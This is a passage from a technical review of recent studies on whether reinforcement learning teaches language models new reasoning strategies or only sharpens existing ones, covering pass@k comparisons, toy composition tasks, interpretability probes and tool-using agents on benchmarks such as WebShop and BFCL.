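Some of the starting scores also look implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned long mathematical reasoning from a stronger DeepSeek model, solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. The older Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, solved 40 percent. A limit on response length could explain this, because a model that reasons at length would often reach the limit before answering. If so, the model might have learned from the short teacher solutions to answer within the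 limit.

Ordinary GRPO without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly more than the full method did. Such a large gain without outside solutions suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting the starting model's score.

The reported figures are also sometimes inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME 2024, one table gives a pass@256 of 60 percent after the full method and another gives 50 percent, while the starting model scored 53.3 percent. The study makes a reasonable case that a little outside help can make problems trainable, but its numbers are weak evidence of how much coverage improves.

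### Does earlier supervised training cause the sharpening?

The result of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model's earlier training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone, supervised training on worked solutions, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The main experiments used grade-school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K.

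After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent, and it also raised pass@32. When supervised training came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities when applied directly after pretraining, and that sharpening appears only when supervised training comes first. They suspect that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has less left to discover.

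On a simpler reading of the same curves, whether reinforcement learning appears to expand a model's abilities or sharpen existing ones depends partly on where one starts measuring. From 10 billion tokens on, both routes reached similar pass@32 scores. Direct reinforcement learning had to produce the whole gain, while in the usual order the supervised stage had already produced most of it.

Supervised tuning cannot explain every crossover either. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base models still overtook them. One possible explanation is that modern pretraining data contains so many worked solutions that training on it has much of the same effect as supervised tuning.

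The test also stops at 32 attempts, while many crossovers come later, so a model that looks better at k = 32 could still fall behind at k = 500. The early results also depended on the random seed. At 4 billion tokens, some runs that differed only in their seed barely improved pass@1 and ended with a lower pass@32. The main curves show the successful runs.

Pretraining mattered more on harder problems. On competition-style problems from MATH, reinforcement learning alone performed worse than the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while making the model four times larger did not. When the supervised stage used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, it produced higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning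 can evidently replace supervised training on a single worked solution per problem, but the model still learns things from a varied set of solutions that it doesn't find by itself.

Bansal and colleagues also compared 5 and 64 attempts per problem and found similar final scores. This suggests that more attempts per problem may not help much on their own, although the small gains in *BroRL* came from a model that had already trained for thousands of steps.

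### Training on one open problem

The most direct test gives training and plain sampling the same number of attempts to beat the best known solution to a problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts, or 25,600 attempts per problem. For comparison, they drew 25,600 attempts from the untrained model and kept the best.

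TTT-Discover differs from ordinary RLVR in two ways. First, it optimizes for the best attempt rather than the average one. It weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward, so with β = 50 a reward of 1.1 counts 148 times as much as a reward of 1.0. It adjusts β during training to keep the updates stable. Second, new attempts usually start from an earlier solution rather than from scratch. When choosing which solution to start from, it favors those that have led to good results but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

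| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program, microseconds on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
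| AtCoder programming contest, score (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

Training beat sampling on every problem in the table and set a new record on four of the five. On the Erdős problem, sampling alone also beat the earlier record, so the untrained model could already produce a new result with enough attempts. But for the GPU program, even the best of 25,600 samples took more than four times as long to run as the trained model's program.

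An experiment on that GPU program shows where the improvement came from. All versions used the same number of attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed them with their own setup, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Training | Attempts build on earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | No | 5,329 |
| For the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
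| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| For the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each attempt starting from scratch, was less than 1 percent better than sampling. Building on earlier solutions cut the time by 61 percent without any training, and training for the best attempts then cut it by another 42 percent. Updating the model therefore helped substantially only when attempts could continue from earlier progress. These figures come from one task, so the proportions may differ on others.

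The comparison also somewhat favors training, because it matches the number of attempts rather than the total computation. Training needs extra computation to update the model, and a full run cost about $500. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) criticizes the lack of a comparison at equal compute and reports that much shorter training works better on its own programming tasks. With ordinary GRPO and 320 attempts in total, performance peaked after one or two steps and then fell. However, that paper aimed for good performance on a small budget, while TTT-Discover looks for one exceptional solution and can succeed even if the average attempt gets worse.

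TTT-Discover also depends on rewards that measure small improvements, such as a slightly faster program or a slightly tighter bound. It therefore avoids the hardest case, in which every attempt fails and earns zero reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call sparse and pass-or-fail rewards the most important problem for future work.

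## When a trained model solves what its starting model cannot, what has it learned?

A model's score can rise from zero because it has learned a new method or because it has learned to put its answer where the checker reads it. To find out which, researchers have built tasks where a program can check every step of a solution, and have measured what training changes inside the model.

### Learning to skip steps

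Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a small language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three longer strings, and each string belongs to only one letter, so a model can reverse any expansion. They call the reverse step a contraction. Three contraction rules might be:

- ae → c
- bc → a
- dff → b

The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each line of a chain applies a single rule and gives the string before the step, the rule and its position, and the string after. The researchers generated all the training data themselves, whereas with Qwen or Llama nobody can rule out that a method appeared somewhere in pretraining.

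For the reinforcement learning stage, a program expands a letter several times, and the model has to contract the result back to that letter. To get from dffae to a, it can write three steps:

dffae → bae → bc → a

A solution earns a reward of 1 if its lines have the right format, each line starts with the string that ended the previous one, and the last line ends in the right letter. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps follow the rules.

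The difficulty comes from a limit of 256 tokens per solution. In the easiest group of problems, the shortest solution made of single steps fits within the limit. In the other groups it is one to four steps too long. The base model solved few of these problems, even with many attempts:

| Steps beyond the token limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
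| 1 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The base model failed all 32,768 attempts at problems in the two hardest groups, so its average success rate there was below about 1 in 11,000, with 95 percent confidence. After GRPO training on problems from the three easiest groups, the model solved problems even in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

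It did this by combining steps. Applying ae → c to bae gives bc, and applying bc → a then gives a. A model that has learned the combined rule

bae → a

can write this as one line and skip bc. It can also apply two independent rules at the same time, as in dffae → bc. Either shortcut reduces the example from three lines to two.

At first, training mainly made the model better at single steps. Combined rules like bae → a became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. Parallel steps came later. The model found new combined rules fastest at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end it was mostly reusing rules from earlier checkpoints. This reuse is good evidence that it had learned methods, since lucky skips would differ from one problem to the next.

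Here, "unsolvable" means that the base model could not solve a problem within the token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time. The experiment shows that training taught the model to solve them in fewer tokens, which is a real change but a narrower one than learning to solve them at all.

### Why copying successes was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards a model's failed attempts and trains it to imitate the successful ones. Both methods used the same problems, the same reward and four attempts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off, while GRPO kept improving. The final gap was largest on the hardest problems.

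The model trained by rejection fine-tuning tried many steps outside the original rules, so too little exploration can't explain the plateau. Most of those steps were invalid, but an invalid step can still lead to a reward because the reward depends only on the format and the last letter. With 20 letters, a model that jumps straight to a random letter will be right about once in 20 attempts.

Rejection fine-tuning imitates the whole of a successful solution, including any invalid steps in it. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes the step more likely if

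k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid jump appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the jump rarer. For rejection fine-tuning, the same jump appears in half of the solutions the model is supposed to imitate.

With unlimited attempts and tiny updates, however, the two methods would move the model in the same direction. They differ because they learn repeatedly from small samples. They also weight problems differently, which could explain part of the gap. If three of four attempts succeed on an easy problem and one of four on a hard one, rejection fine-tuning gets three examples from the easy problem and one from the hard one. GRPO gives the successes on each of the two problems the same total weight. Rejection fine-tuning also keeps training on problems the model always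 solves, while GRPO learns nothing from them.

### What pretraining had to supply

Whether combined steps appeared depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly that data favored contractions, and at the lowest settings, reinforcement learning never reliably produced combined steps. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction was 1 in 4 at the lowest setting and 4 in 7 at their usual setting.

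A stronger preference for contractions makes them both more common and more likely to follow one another. To test which mattered, the researchers created data with as many contractions as an intermediate setting but fewer in a row. The model trained on this data did about as badly as the one trained at a low setting. The model seems to have needed examples with sustained chains of contractions before it could learn to compress them, even though no pretraining example showed a compressed step.

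### The same effect in a pretrained model

The combined rules in this language are fixed strings, so the model may have memorized the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B simplifies logic circuits. The circuits use ⊕, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is always false, so A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) equals A. A model can remove the two gates one at a time or both in one step.

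Supervised training first taught Qwen to remove single gates, which were written in made-up symbols so that the model could not recognize them. Qwen then trained with GRPO under a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the limit but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 problems that were one step too long, 20 of 40 that were two steps too long, 6 of 40 that were three steps too long and 4 of 40 that were four steps too long. A program checked every step, and every successful solution was valid throughout. All the solutions to the longer problems used at least one combined step.

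| Combined rule (∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", ¬ is "not") | Needed during GRPO training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorized strings. It also applied the third rule, which training had never required.

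Qwen seems to have learned a specific procedure, which is to remove a part of an expression that is always true or always false and simplify what remains in one step. It had very probably seen all four rules in pretraining, since they are standard Boolean algebra. But if reinforcement learning had only connected the made-up symbols to that knowledge, the model should sometimes have used the fourth rule too.

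### Learning to compose known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested composition on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighboring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh".

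In the first stage, the model learned what each function does. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, it practiced on some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
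|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1 to 15 percent. Both the method and the practice problems mattered, since reinforcement learning on single functions was not enough, and neither was imitating successful solutions to pairs.

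More attempts did not help the starting model catch up on hard problems. On problems with five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points on the first attempt and by about 25 after roughly a thousand. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the crossover comes partly from testing on problems the base model can already solve, where training can add little.

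The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17 percent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions raised this to 35 percent, although that training included no Countdown puzzles. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely.

But Llama was almost certainly trained on a lot of code with nested functions, so composition was not new to it. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that in a large pretrained model, it is hard to separate learning to compose from strengthening an existing habit. The first stage may also have weakened that habit, because it trained the model on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function. Afterward, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the composition entirely.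 Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error, but perhaps partly by restoring what the first stage had suppressed.

### Knowing the parts is not enough

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stand for the numbers. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions to single problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five linked problems then brought no improvement. When the worked solutions included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, and acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

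An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests an explanation. Three small models learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and to add 3 to the first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the two Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B solved 48 percent on the first attempt, averaged over three runs.

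Before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes were evidently enough for GRPO to build on. A hundred worked examples of combinations gave Qwen3-1.7B a similar start, raising its accuracy from zero to 6 percent, and GRPO then raised it to 45 percent.

This could reconcile the earlier results. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained already solved about 5 percent of three-function problems, so at least one of its 16 attempts at each easier two-function problem would often have succeeded. The model in the arithmetic experiment may have had no successes to learn from. Whether reinforcement learning can teach a combination seems to depend more on whether the model ever puts the parts together by chance than on how well it knows them. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the parts adds anything to the predictions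 one can make by counting full successes.

Practice on combinations also helps outside such toy tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) uses mathematics problems linked so that solving one requires the answer to another. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on two-part problems instead of ordinary ones raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent.

### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for new internal features instead of new steps. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as arithmetic symbols or the start of a paragraph. They built a single dictionary from 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow each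 feature through 600 training steps of GRPO on mathematics problems.

Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. The features that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the starting model's activity as it wrote:

| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Correct answer in any format | Required format used |
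|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain from GRPO. Accuracy on the measure that GRPO rewarded more than tripled, but the share of answers that were correct regardless of format hardly changed, so the model mostly learned how to present an answer in this short run.

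Longer training had a larger effect: after another 2,000 steps, 40.8 percent of answers were correct when any format was accepted, compared with 30.0 percent for the starting model in the same test. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had only 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 problems and could partly be due to chance.

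They also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 29 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, that it had failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is a clear case of sharpening, but the test could hardly have found expansion because the problems were already within the base model's reach. "Failed" meant only that the base model's single most likely answer was wrong, and its sampled answers were right 23.5 percent of the time on average.

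Prompting the base model with worked examples gives a better idea of how much it already knew. On GSM8K, the examples raised its accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 76.0 percent of the model trained with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while the trained model reached 61.4 percent. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

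A dictionary of features is also better at revealing new features than changes in how a model uses existing ones. Du and colleagues identified a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Switching them off lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, but switching them on in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Training had apparently changed how long the model kept using them, which switching them on by a fixed amount could not reproduce.

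Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the role of timing more directly. They found directions in a base model's activity that prompt it to, for example, check a result or set a subgoal. They used the trained model to determine when to apply each direction while the base model generated the text. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76 percent of the gap between base and trained model, although it affected only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. For four distilled models, it closed only 11 percent on average. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to use abilities they already had, while distillation changed the abilities themselves.

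### Is a new combination a new strategy?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a way to solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, and point out that psychologists describe human learning similarly. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare combined steps to the patterns that chess experts recognize and to lemmas in mathematics. The axioms already imply a lemma, but proving a useful one is still a discovery because it makes other proofs easier to find.

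Qu's experiment supports this view, because models that had mastered both operations still couldn't combine them. In Gemma's case, reinforcement learning supplied the missing ability. A fixed set of steps also leaves much to discover, because 20 different steps can form 3.2 million sequences of five.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues take the opposite view. They count chaining as an improvement to an existing method and say that no new patterns of reasoning emerged in their experiments. Gemma's rare successes also fit this description, because GRPO trained the model to do often what it had already done a few times by chance. It isn't wrong to call this sharpening, but the term would also cover almost any discovery made by trial and error.

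The better objection is that reinforcement learning did not teach the models component skills they lacked in any of these experiments. Qu also trained models on only one of the two operations, and all three still scored zero after GRPO. The circuit model never found the one rule that needed a different kind of simplification. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on *OMEGA* stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a different approach from the one the model had practiced.

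A combination should count as a new strategy if the starting model almost never produces it and the trained model uses it reliably on new problems. The combined steps in the circuit experiment meet this standard, but the 29 GSM8K problems do not.

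## Do the same results hold for agents that use tools over many turns?

Yue and colleagues did not test agents, but they thought feedback from an environment might let reinforcement learning teach a model new abilities. Two groups tested agents in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Zhai and colleagues report that a trained search agent answered questions its starting model could not. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models often solve more agent tasks than their trained versions when both get 128 attempts at each task.

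### Counting attempts and turns together

Zhai and colleagues measure agents with pass@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to T times. They estimate it for each T with the usual pass@k formula. When T = 0, the agent cannot use the tool, and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Increasing T lets the agent go further within each attempt instead of giving it more attempts.

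They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 100 problems of each of three types:

- *Mathematics* from MATH-500, without any tool.
- *Comparison questions*, such as which of two people was born first. These need two searches, but the agent can plan both from the question alone.
- *Bridge questions*, such as the one about the film director's nationality, where the second search depends on the result of the first.

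The questions that need searches came from HotPotQA, a dataset built so that each answer draws on two paragraphs. For each question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, including the two needed.

One agent trained with GRPO on 200 questions, half comparison and half bridge. Another learned to imitate one expert trajectory for each of the same questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved with up to five searches per attempt.

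| Agent | Comparison, 1 attempt | Comparison, 64 attempts | Bridge, 1 attempt | Bridge, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.6 | 82 | 36.3 | 77 |
| After imitation | 39.8 | 85 | 27.4 | 73 |
| After GRPO | 27.8 | 86 | 33.5 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the usual crossover was reversed. The GRPO agent did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt, matched it at about four, and led by 4 points at 64. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, both solved 84 problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when a task requires linking several steps.

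### Five questions gained and one lost

The GRPO agent's 4-point lead on bridge questions comes from five questions that only it solved and one that only the starting model solved. If the two were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time. Comparison questions also split five to one. Pooling both types gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. This is some evidence of a gain on search questions, but it comes from one training run of one model.

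The agent's lead over the starting model also changed a lot late in the run. After 850 of 1,000 training steps, the agent solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. A variant that received a bonus for unusual searches gained four questions and lost three, though its run ended early.

Zhai and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling attempts at the same 100 questions, so the intervals don't cover the variation that would come from different questions or a second training run. Even without that variation, they range from two to eight questions gained and from one to five lost. The GRPO agent solved 81 bridge questions in the original data but an average of 77 in the resampled data. A question solved once in 64 attempts counts as unsolved in more than a third of the resamples, and a question never solved can't count as solved in any of them. Several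 of the 81 must therefore have been solved only once or twice.

The results for smaller T also suggest that the gain does not come from linking searches. The starting model solved 67 percent of bridge questions with a single search and 64 attempts, even though these questions in principle need two searches. It solved only 3 percent with no search, so it was not simply recalling the answers. With only ten paragraphs to search, one well-chosen query can often find the paragraph that contains the answer. The GRPO agent's lead was 4 points with one search, 4 with two, 2 with three and 4 with five, so it did not grow as linking became possible.

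On comparison questions, the starting model's accuracy with one attempt fell from 31.6 percent when it could search twice to 18.6 percent when it could search five times. Zhai and colleagues prove that extra turns can't lower the score, but the proof assumes that an agent won't use turns it doesn't need. The starting model may have kept searching when it should have answered. With two searches, it did slightly better than the GRPO agent, which scored 29.9 percent.

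The trajectories are better evidence for linking. On all five gained bridge questions, the starting model found the right first paragraph but then rephrased its first question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked the wrong name. The GRPO agent began with nearly the same search but copied the right name from the result.

Zhai and colleagues describe the underlying change as reweighting. In 200 successful trajectories of the GRPO agent, the search queries were quite predictable under the starting model, with a perplexity of 2.07, and the reasoning was less so, at 3.08. Training apparently changed how the agent used search results more than what it searched for. Reweighting is compatible with expansion at 64 attempts, since solutions that were previously too rare to appear can become common, but it does not support expansion in the strict sense that the paper defines.

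Another, simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that training mainly made the agent's attempts more varied. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model produced 40 different sequences of searches on average, and the GRPO agent produced 45. The GRPO agent's attempts were individually less accurate but, as a set, more likely to include a success. Raising the sampling temperature often has the same effects without any training. Zhai and colleagues sampled all the agents at 0.7 and list other temperatures among the most important tests still to run. If the starting model also reached 81 percent at a somewhat higher temperature, the case for expansion would largely disappear.

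The contrast with imitation has stronger statistical support. The GRPO agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitating agent missed, and the imitating agent solved one that the GRPO agent missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The imitating agent also produced only 15 different search sequences per question. But Zhai and colleagues built its training examples from HotPotQA's answer key, so each search in them was the exact title of a paragraph that contained the evidence, which an agent without the key often can't know. The result may therefore reflect these examples more than imitation in general.

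### Mathematics with a code interpreter

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality of the training examples made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. One was trained on complete attempts by a larger model that had used the interpreter, and the other on ordinary written solutions in which tool calls had replaced some of the steps. With 32 attempts per problem, the first solved 72.9 percent of AIME 2025 problems and the second solved 22.2 percent.

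They then applied reinforcement learning to the models trained on real attempts, using 30,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Their baseline was GRPO with a KL penalty and the usual clipping limit of 20 percent. A modified recipe penalized overlong responses and raised the upper clipping limit to 28 percent so that rare tokens could become common faster.

With the modified recipe, average accuracy and pass@32 both rose by more than 10 points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 33.2 to 70.9 percent. The baseline reached 54.7 percent at best and showed the usual trade-off, in which pass@32 falls as accuracy rises.

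Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement in both scores to the tool, which gives the model outside information to learn from. But both recipes used the same tool and only one improved both scores, so access to a tool was not enough. They did not run the modified recipe without the tool, so it is unclear whether the tool was necessary. They attribute the baseline's failure to its clipping and its KL penalty. The clipping is more likely to be the cause, because the penalty was weak. At its strength of 0.001, under the ideal reweighting formula, training could multiply the odds of one response over another by e^1,000 if it earned one more point of reward.

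Having to use the tool may also have lowered the model's initial score. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 63.3 percent on AIME 2024 when it reasoned without tools but only 17.9 percent as an agent. Fine-tuning raised the agent score to 33.2 percent, still far below the score without tools. Much of the later rise to 70.9 percent could therefore come from the model regaining the use of mathematical ability it already had but couldn't apply in an unfamiliar setting. Also, a gain of 10 points in pass@32 is only three AIME problems.

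### Fourteen models before and after post-training

Oh and colleagues tested many more models: 14 pairs of publicly available models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and the version its developer released after *post-training*, which means all the training stages that follow pretraining. These stages can include imitation, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, but the developers have not fully disclosed them.

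Every model made 128 attempts at each task in three benchmarks:

- *BFCL*, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where a model carries out a series of user requests by calling functions. A program compares the resulting state of the environment with the correct one. The test used 200 tasks.
- *WebShop*, a simulated shop with 1,000 products, where a model has up to 30 actions to find and buy an item that matches a description. Only a perfect match counted as a success. The test used 500 tasks.
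- *ACEBench*, a collection of tool-use problems. Of the 770 tasks, only 20 were multi-turn agent tasks, so this benchmark says little about long interactions.

The most striking result was on WebShop, where the base Gemma-4-31B model solved 87.6 percent of the tasks within 128 attempts and the post-trained model solved 56.0 percent. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model solved in every attempt from 0 to 26.0 percent, but it also raised the share that the model never solved from 12.4 to 44.0 percent. Of the 500 tasks, the base model solved 165 that the post-trained model did not, while the post-trained model solved 7 that the base model did not, a split far too uneven to be chance.

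The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts, but for the smallest Gemma-4 model, it had not done so after 128. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family caught up after about 22 attempts, while the smallest stayed behind throughout. Oh and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly gives small models basic skills they lack, such as writing a valid tool call. Large base models already have those skills, so they can lose more from post-training.

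But the results differ greatly between benchmarks. The table counts the pairs in which one model solved significantly more tasks within 128 attempts, judging by Oh and colleagues' 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |

On BFCL, post-training usually increased coverage. Only on WebShop and ACEBench did it usually reduce it.

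Luck may explain part of this difference. In WebShop, an agent can buy the right item by chance, although Oh and colleagues argue that a flawed attempt can't earn credit in these benchmarks because the program checks what the agent did. Suppose a search turns up ten plausible products, only one of which is right, and that one comes in ten combinations of color and size. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, which gives it a 72 percent chance of at least one success in 128. Guessing rarely works in BFCL because its tasks need several correct calls with exact arguments. Still, successes this rare can't explain why the largest Gemma base model pulled ahead after three attempts, so it must have been solving many of the disputed tasks fairly often.

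### How much depends on the harness

Base models have never learned the format chat models use to receive messages and call tools, so Oh and colleagues gave every base model the same simple harness. It presents the task as plain text without solved examples, lists the tools as Python functions with short descriptions, and has the model write each call in a marked block. A program reads the block, runs the call, and adds the result to the text. The harness stops generation when the model starts to write the tool's reply itself.

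On BFCL, eight base models were tested with both the standard chat format and the harness. Six of them solved no tasks in the chat format, even with 32 attempts per task. One of those six, Gemma-4-31B, solved 86.5 percent of the tasks with the harness. A researcher who had used only the chat format would have concluded that post-training created the ability.

Oh and colleagues used the harness only for base models and gave post-trained models each benchmark's standard format. To see how much this choice matters, they tested eight pairs in both formats. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved within 32 attempts.

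| Benchmark | Base, standard format | Base, harness | Post-trained, standard format | Post-trained, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 15.2 | 49.1 | 61.9 | 37.1 |
| WebShop | 39.5 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| ACEBench | 89.2 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

On BFCL, the post-trained models lead by 47 points when both use the standard format, but the base models lead by 12 when both use the harness. Each format suits one kind of model. Oh and colleagues reasonably let each kind use its better format, and the post-trained models then lead by 13 points.

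When both versions of Gemma-4-31B used the harness on WebShop, the base model solved 78.4 percent of the tasks within 32 attempts and the post-trained model solved 54.4 percent, so a difference in format doesn't explain the base model's lead. The base model lost that lead only in the standard format, where it solved 38.8 percent.

The post-trained models were also at a disadvantage because Oh and colleagues switched off the *thinking mode* that some of them have, in which they reason at length before acting. They wanted to compare models fairly across families and to avoid giving one side much more computation per attempt. But if reinforcement learning mainly improved this long reasoning, the comparison misses part of what training did. When they tested two large models on BFCL with thinking switched on, the post-trained models improved, but the base models still caught up at large k. They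 report no such test for WebShop, where the losses were largest.

### What the sharpening tax measures

To sum up each comparison in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts. For a budget of K attempts, they calculate

S(K) = average of (pass@K − pass@k) over k = 1, …, K − 1, divided by (1 − pass@1)

sharpening tax = S(K) of the base model − S(K) of the post-trained model

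S(K) is high when a model often fails at first but succeeds after many attempts, and zero when extra attempts add nothing. A positive tax means the base model benefits more from repeated attempts than the post-trained model.

With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The base model solved more tasks than the post-trained model in only 26 combinations, so a positive tax doesn't always mean that post-training reduced coverage. In several of those 26, the difference was tiny.

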